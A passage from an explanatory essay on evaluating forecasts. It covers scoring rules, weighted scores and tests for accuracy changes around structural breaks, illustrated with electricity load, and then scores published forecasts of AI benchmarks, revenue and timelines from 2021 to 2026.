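for stating the probability *p*. Days without a high load cost nothing, so the best answer is always 100%.

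Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public mostly examines forecasts after a disaster, which makes honest forecasters look incompetent and habitual doomsayers look wise. One of their examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

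One simulation used 10,000 randomly drawn outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A well-informed forecaster knew the predictable part, while an uninformed one always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
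|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This distortion depends on how hard the outcomes are to predict, and when the unpredictable part was small, the well-informed forecaster was best on the extremes too.

Real data gave a similar reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, an autoregressive model with drifting coefficients and volatility had the best CRPS, 0.292 against 0.330 for the version with fixed ones. But in quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of them, the fixed version scored slightly better one quarter ahead (0.654 against 0.659) and clearly better four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970), so someone choosing a model by its record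 in bad quarters would have rejected the drifting one. The restricted scores also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) points out that giving extreme days extra weight has the same fault as giving them all the weight. If a high day counts nine times as much as any other, a forecaster who believes the chance of one is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 50%.

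Checks for bias can go wrong in the same way. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket that forecasts average sales of each item. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts look too high for slow sellers, and for similar reasons they look too low for the best sellers. This happens even when every forecast is right on average. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead of by sales. Items with a forecast of ten sales should sell ten on average, and days with a load forecast of 1,100 MW should average 1,100 MW.

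### Scores weighted by threshold

Evaluators who care most about high load can emphasise it without discarding days. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold *z*, and the threshold-weighted version gives some thresholds more weight than others:

twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) × (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

As before, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that load will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual load. The score stays proper because the weight *w* depends only on the threshold, not on the actual load. A simple choice is *w* = 1 for thresholds of 1,000 MW or more and *w* = 0 for lower thresholds.

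For a forecast without uncertainty, that choice gives the absolute error after raising any forecast or outcome below 1,000 MW to 1,000 MW. A forecast of 1,200 MW gets a penalty of 200 on a day when load reaches only 900 MW, so false alarms count. A forecast of 950 MW gets no penalty on that day, but it gets a penalty of 100 if load reaches 1,100 MW.

In the simulation, weighting the range of the highest 5% of outcomes gave the well-informed forecaster a score of 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The ranking was correct again, but the first two were very close. In the US data, the drifting model also regained its lead for GDP growth one quarter ahead, scoring 0.052 against 0.062.

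*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares an AI weather model with a physics-based one and calls twCRPS the most widely used score of its kind. It also mentions a case where meteorologists beat automated guidance on extreme temperatures, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error.

Lerch and colleagues found that weighting scores toward extreme outcomes rarely makes a statistical test better at distinguishing two forecasters. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the extreme range (record load, for example) the lower probability scores better, even if that probability was far too low.

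Threshold weights also don't isolate a structural break. French load in the lockdown was similar to that of a normal Saturday, so its level was unexpected for a weekday but not extreme. Judging forecasts through a break requires scoring them over a specific time window.

### Safe and unsafe windows

Choosing the scoring period by its outcomes can reward biased forecasts. If an analyst scores only the days when load was at least 10% below normal, a forecaster who always predicts low load will do well.

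A window is safe if it depends on a fact that was public before the forecast deadline, such as a lockdown already in force, an announced limit on a cable or a forecast temperature above 30°C. Forecasters then know that tomorrow will count whatever the load turns out to be, so they still do best by reporting what they believe. If forecasts are due at 09:20 and a cable fails at noon, an analyst who scores that afternoon separately is selecting by outcome.

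Starting the scoring period at a break date found afterwards biases the scores somewhat. An analyst who looks for the day when load dropped will pick a start date with surprisingly low load, so the first few days favour anyone who habitually forecasts low. If the window has a fixed length, the later days are scored whatever the load turns out to be, and this advantage fades.

Dating the break from the models' own errors is riskier. Suppose models A and B are equally good and the monthly gap between their errors varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 MW. An analyst who picks the one month out of twelve in which A did best against B will find A ahead by about 1.6 MW on average.

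The analyst can reduce the problem by taking the date from government records or another source outside the scored data, using the same dates for every model, fixing the length of the window in advance, and showing the results for start dates a few days earlier and later.

### Tests for changing accuracy

Giacomini and Rossi proposed the fluctuation test, which checks whether relative accuracy changed over time, in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. It averages the loss difference *d* over a window that moves through the data, whereas the Diebold–Mariano test averages it over the whole period. The analyst divides each average by its standard error and looks for the largest value. With windows covering 30% of the data, that value has to exceed about 3.0 for significance at the 5% level, instead of the usual 2, because searching many windows makes a large value more likely to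 appear by chance. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test*, the manual page for a software version, lists the required inputs: two series of losses, the share of the data in each window, the number of lags used to allow for persistence, and a confidence level.

Rossi applied the test to forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the full period, a forecast of no change had a slightly lower squared error than a model based on interest rates, but the test indicated that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, reran the comparison with a correction for persistence in the loss differences. They found no evidence that the interest-rate model was significantly better at any time.

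They also simulated two models whose ranking flipped once, a third of the way through the evaluation. However large the flip was, the fluctuation test detected it at most about 90% of the time with 30% windows and at most about 37% with 70% windows, because a big change in *d* looks like persistent noise and raises the standard error. Martins and Perron recommend testing *d* directly for structural breaks. That test can't detect a constant gap, so an analyst who finds no break should then run an ordinary test of the average.

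Neither the fluctuation test nor the Diebold–Mariano test can detect very short shocks. Suppose *d* is zero on 99 days and 1,000 MW on one. Its average is 10 MW and its standard deviation about 100 MW, so the standard error is 100/√100 = 10 MW and the test statistic is 1. Doubling the shock doubles both the average and the standard error, so the statistic stays at 1, below the roughly 2 needed for significance.

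Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, tested professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US GDP growth against a benchmark of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the forecasters' typical error was 0.37 percentage points, against 1.66 for the benchmark, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 widened the gap in errors, to 0.59 against 3.77, but the statistic shrank to −1.92, which is no longer significant.

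Iacone and colleagues suggest two alternatives. If the date of the shock is known, the S test checks whether the squared gap on that date is unusually large compared with the gaps in calm periods. If the date is unknown, the MAX procedure checks whether any gap in a monitoring period exceeds every gap in an earlier training period. In a simulation with 80 periods and a large shock in the last one, the S test detected the change 67% of the time and MAX 61%, against 3% for Diebold–Mariano and 2% for the fluctuation test. Both alternatives rarely detected a difference when one forecaster was better throughout. They also use squared gaps, which don't show which forecaster did better, so the analyst has to check that separately.

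Iacone and colleagues advise leaving such short periods out of the pooled comparison. This makes the test for normal times more reliable, but the analyst should report the excluded days separately, since those days often cost users the most.

#### One model before and after

The forecast breakdown test compares a single model with its own past. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define

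surprise loss = loss on a new forecast − average loss on the data used to fit the model.

The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a value above 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. It needs the losses from fitting and from forecasting, the date that separates them, and a rule for refitting the model.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018) show in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* that the test loses power if the break doesn't fall on the separating date. For some choices of date, a larger break even makes detection less likely. Trying many dates helps but requires higher critical values. Refitting the model as data arrive also weakens the test, because the fitting errors start to reflect the new conditions. An operator should therefore keep refitting the model used for forecasts but test a frozen copy.

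A detected breakdown may mean only that the data have become noisier, not that the model is at fault. Rossi points out that a model's coefficients can change without affecting its accuracy, and that its accuracy can change while the coefficients stay fixed. For example, a model that ignores temperature gets worse when temperatures become more variable, even if each degree has the same effect on load as before. She therefore recommends testing the errors, not the coefficients.

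#### Which model to use tomorrow

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask whether information available at the time of the forecast predicts which model will do better. Their test uses the differences in loss between the models and one or more such facts, for example whether a lockdown is in force or which model had the smaller error yesterday, to check whether those facts help to predict the next difference.

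In the invented year, the two models have nearly the same average error, but whether the shock is under way is a good predictor of which one does better. Using the steady model on calm days and the fast one during the shock would have given an MAE of 11.2 MW, against about 14 MW for either model alone.

The test can't find a pattern linked to a fact the analyst left out. A lockdown also provides only one episode to learn from, however many days it lasts. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis under test, equal expected accuracy given what is known at the time, can't be true when forecasters refit their models on a rolling window. If so, rejecting it is weak evidence that one model is better.

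### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, attribute most forecast failure to breaks that shift the mean of the data. They define forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than a model's fit to past data or its earlier record would suggest.

Many models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run mean. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's load as

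0.2 × 1,000 MW + 0.8 × today's load.

If load settles at 900 MW after a break, the model forecasts 920 MW every day, 20 MW too high, until someone changes it. A forecast that repeats today's load is right from the second day. If instead the weights change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2 while the mean stays at 1,000 MW, the old model is still right on average.

Clements and Hendry simulated both kinds of change with two linked variables. Changing the model's intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the error, with the long-run means held fixed, left the data looking almost the same. Moving the means by only three standard deviations changed the data drastically.

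Their argument is theoretical. To apply it, a forecaster needs to know what mean the model returns to and have recent data to compare with it. It can't help with the first error after a shift, because nobody can correct for a shift they didn't anticipate, and one surprising day doesn't reveal whether the shift will last. A forecaster can mainly control the errors on the following days, for example by adding the latest error to the next forecast. An evaluation should therefore measure the first errors separately from the speed of recovery.

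### What to report through a break

A useful report gives the error before the break, at its onset and after it, along with the time to recover, and compares each with a benchmark forecast. The table shows these figures for the invented year, with each model's skill relative to the benchmark in brackets. Only the fast model adapts, which takes it a week.

| | Steady model | Fast model | Benchmark |
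|---|---|---|---|
| MAE before the shock | 10 MW (38%) | 13 MW (19%) | 16 MW |
| MAE on days 1–7 | 60 MW (−20%) | 48 MW (4%) | 50 MW |
| MAE on days 8–30 | 60 MW (−200%) | 18 MW (10%) | 20 MW |
| Days to recover | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| MAE after the shock | 10 MW (38%) | 13 MW (19%) | 16 MW |

Recovery time is the number of days before the first run of seven days that each have an error of 20 MW or less, which is 1.25 times the benchmark's error before the shock. The threshold has to be the same for every model, because a model that had always been poor would recover sooner if it only had to return to its own earlier error. The steady model recovers on this measure only because load returned to normal. In practice, the fast model's error would also jump a second time when load returned to normal, but the example leaves this out.

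The period after the break should start on the same date for every model. If it started when each model recovered, every model would look good, however long it took to recover. Daily or weekly errors are also necessary, because a single average over seven and a half weeks, as in the later period of the French study, can't show when a model recovered.

The onset week of an unannounced break is chosen with hindsight, so a forecaster who always predicts a collapse will score well in it. The same forecaster will have a very large error before the break, so the report should always show the pre-break error alongside the onset error. If a model still hasn't recovered when the data end, the report should give its recovery time as "more than" the number of days observed, because leaving the model out would make the typical recovery look faster than it was.

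## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Few predictions about AI include a number, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts that do, and enough outcomes are now known to score some of them.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran an early experiment in forecasting AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) both expected too little progress. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, the actual score fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. The superforecasters,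 who worked through the company Hypermind, made the forecasts furthest below the actual scores.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute called it the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Participants answered 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 that had outcomes by mid-2025.

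The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
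| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' four probabilities have an average log score of 2.60 and the experts' have 1.55, where lower is better. These four bad misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. That makes them closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. All four outcomes were also high, and scoring only high outcomes favours forecasters who habitually expect rapid progress, just as scoring only days of high load favours those who habitually forecast high load.

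Both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate technology.

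Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants, including experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change can't have worked well on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, so its advantage must have come from the other questions.

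The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Most forecasts on the AI questions missed in the same direction, so combining them could do little to help, as with load models after a structural break.

The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

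### The 2025 survey of benchmarks and revenue

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development.

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

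OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best scores on some of the tests, so the table gives two starting values for those tests. Revenue is the combined annualised figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Question | Value before o3 | Value after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
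| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

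Four of the tests use percentages, so their errors can be added up. The median forecast missed by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 20 on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath, or 40.4 in total. A forecast of no change from the scores that stood after o3 would have missed by 9.2, 47, 48.1 and 16.7 points, or 121.0 in total. The median's skill score against no change is 1 − 40.4/121.0, or 67%.

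If the no-change forecast starts from the scores before o3, its errors add up to 159.7 points and the skill rises to 75%. The lower skill figure is fairer to most of the respondents because 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The AI forecasters' skill of 67% is more than double that of the team that won the post-COVID load competition, but it was measured against a much weaker baseline, a forecast of no change. The record score on a fixed test can't fall, so no change is the lowest possible outcome. If the record rises by *r* points in a year, any forecast of a rise of more than zero and less than 2*r* beats that baseline. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a rise of 16.3 points after o3. The actual rise was 9.2 points, so the forecast was too high by more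 than three-quarters of the actual rise but still beat the baseline.

The median forecast's skill is much lower against a slightly better baseline. One such baseline assumes that every score closes half its remaining gap to 100% within the year. It would have missed by 51.1 points in total, and the median forecast's skill against it is only 21%. The choice of one half is arbitrary and nobody proposed the rule at the time, but anyone could have applied it without knowing anything about the tests.

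The four errors are also less precise than they look. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's testing, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose figure for o3 was 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI later raised its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error on that test.

The median forecast on FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two groups of forecasters made opposite errors. Those who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the outcome, and those who answered after it had a median about 10% above. The accuracy of the combined median was lucky, since nobody had weighted the groups to achieve it, and it doesn't mean that many people had the right number.

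On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents relied on a general impression that the test was hard instead of extrapolating earlier scores, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, many reasoned that companies were optimising their models for the test and that scores would soon approach its ceiling. Epoch AI's analyst thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

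#### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

Revenue was the largest underestimate. The $4.7 billion starting figure given to respondents was partly out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast to the correct figure would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, faster than the median forecast implied. Many respondents had written that they were extrapolating two- to threefold increases.

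Respondents made the opposite mistake on public concern, which they overestimated. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, but it reached about 0.6%. A forecast that repeated the 2024 figure of 0.45% would have had roughly an eighth of the error. A no-change forecast is easy to beat on test scores but hard to beat on public opinion, so a skill score averaged over both would be a poor measure of skill on either.

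Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

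#### The forecast ranges

Up to 149 respondents per question added an 80% range to their forecast, and Epoch AI counted how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

The 906 ranges together had a coverage of 77%, close to the target, but this is a test on only seven events because every respondent forecast the same seven outcomes. The ranges were somewhat too wide on three questions and much too narrow on revenue, where respondents had expected steady growth. The British electricity price forecasts also had coverage that looked right on average but was poor in the most extreme case.

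### Grading the "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with quantitative predictions in which AI companies automate their own research over the next few years. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That number depends on how they averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, largely because seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The writers preferred the category average because they consider computing power less informative about capabilities. Their reasons are sensible, but they were scoring their own predictions when they made that choice.

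The separate results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
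- Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the writers had originally published. That curve contained an error.
- AI's contribution to the speed of software research was behind, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

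Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. One clear miss was the leading company's advantage over competitors, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the writers now put at zero to two months.

A scenario is hard to score because it gives a single path with no range around it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that *AI 2027* described its writers' most likely path and that their median dates were later. A pace below 1, meaning progress slower than in the scenario, is therefore roughly what they should have expected. By August 2026 the overall pace had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9.

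### Counting hits

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following one. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions graded since 2018 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The most recent batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten, plus five partial hits.

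The writers scored 75% on their 2018 to 2024 predictions about industry, such as product launches and adoption, counting partial hits as half. They scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. They attribute many of the misses to timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which happened, but not within the year. They also say that grading involves judgement and tell readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

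The predictions carry no probabilities, which makes their hit rate hard to interpret. If the writers had given each prediction a 50% chance, then 33 full hits in 69 would be excellent calibration. If they had believed 90%, their average Brier score would be 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. The record doesn't show which is closer. The writers reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events, but judging this would require a base rate for each event, which they don't give.

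Forecasts were mostly too optimistic in a smaller tally, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five predictions by well-known figures, and only the forecast of a mathematical olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress. One, for example, was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the "loudest" public predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

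### The expert panel and the results of 2026

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Most of its questions resolve in 2030 or later, but some have already resolved.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with results in October 2026. One question asked about the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Another used LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

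| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of the three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
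| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The time-horizon medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR, the organisation that measures these horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which doubled the record to 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecasters had expected this rise to take the rest of the year, but it happened before the survey closed.

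Every result in the table has passed its forecast or nearly reached it, but the table is biased towards underestimates because it counts results before the deadline. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the quantity passes it, perhaps in July, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of the year. Todd expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and suspects that this is too high, but nobody can confirm that yet.

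Early counting less easily explains the size of the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd gives two reasons for them. One was doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so the forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other was misjudging how scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%.

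Mathematics produced the widest gap between forecast and result. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. Their median answer was about 2054. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, on 20 November with the company's internal models.

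The panel expert who said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, a mild penalty, because scoring a forecast at a single deadline ignores that the event came 14 years early. A forecaster who gave a full distribution over dates, with most of its weight in the late 2030s, would do far worse on CRPS.

Most panellists correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a new survey in January 2026 and closed it on the 25th. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up of AI research and public opinion at the end of 2026.

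### Timelines revised in both directions

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will take over its own development, and has revised its forecasts repeatedly in the past year. The forecasts can't be scored yet because none of the events has happened, but the revisions show how far a careful group's forecasts can move within a few months.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in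 them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially revised their forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, the earliest forecast among them gave even odds of such an AI before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

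Their main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, the log score for that forecast is at least 3.2.

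But METR's figure is an estimate, and the group said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, the part due to AI would be about 1.2-fold, and the August model would look much better. The new dates rest partly on the same estimate. Lifland and colleagues checked them with several simple extrapolations. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well moved the date later.

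The revision also reverses part of the earlier grading. In February, AI's contribution to research speed was one of the areas where reality lagged behind *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the closely related speed-up of overall progress five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's writers had used the February result to move its dates later, which was the wrong direction according to the newer evidence.

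Other forecasters have also revised their views. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. The survey of reactions also includes many sceptics.

### Who was too slow, and about what

Sorting the results by subject shows a clearer pattern than sorting them by forecaster.

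| Subject | Forecasts that were too low | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of mathematics and general knowledge | Tournament groups; researchers surveyed in 2024; expert panel | – |
| Fixing software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | – | 2025 survey; *AI 2027* |
| Company revenue | 2025 survey; superforecasters on the panel; *AI 2027*, slightly | – |
| Public concern, company valuations | – | 2025 survey (concern); *AI 2027* (valuations) |
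| Deals, hardware and geopolitics | – | State of AI Report, mostly by being early |

Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and how much revenue they would earn. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where two groups in 2025 both expected higher scores than AI systems achieved. Forecasters more often overestimated how soon investors, governments and the public would react. They underestimated revenue by more over time. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure for that month at about $65 billion.

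Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did in both of the early studies. That gap has since narrowed, and on some questions it has reversed. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Company leaders overestimated the pace of progress, though only slightly according to Todd, who suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

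Short timelines did not help much with the scored questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly worse at forecasting AI test results than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). Members of the AI Futures Project who published their names did well, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but scored worst on questions where they had overestimated progress.

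The most important disagreements have not yet been scored. If AI that outperforms professionals in every desk-based occupation arrives this century, the median expert on the panel expects the panel to agree by 2050 that it exists, and the median superforecaster expects agreement by 2047. Lifland and colleagues give close to even odds that AI will have comparable abilities before 2028. Test results and revenue from a few years of rapid growth aren't yet enough to tell which forecast is more accurate.

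## How AI progress differs from electricity demand

The post-COVID load competition gave every team 720 hourly outcomes in 30 days. Only ten of the eleven questions in the 2025 AI survey had produced outcomes after a year, because OpenAI dropped one of the risk categories. Most of the methods that worked on electricity need a steady supply of outcomes and a quantity whose meaning stays the same, and AI progress offers less of both.

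### Ten outcomes a year

Neither 720 nor ten is the true amount of evidence. Errors in neighbouring hours are alike, so a month of load is worth somewhere between 30 and 720 independent tests. The AI outcomes overlap too, since one strong model can set records on several tests at once, as o3 did while the survey was open. If the errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as

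*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

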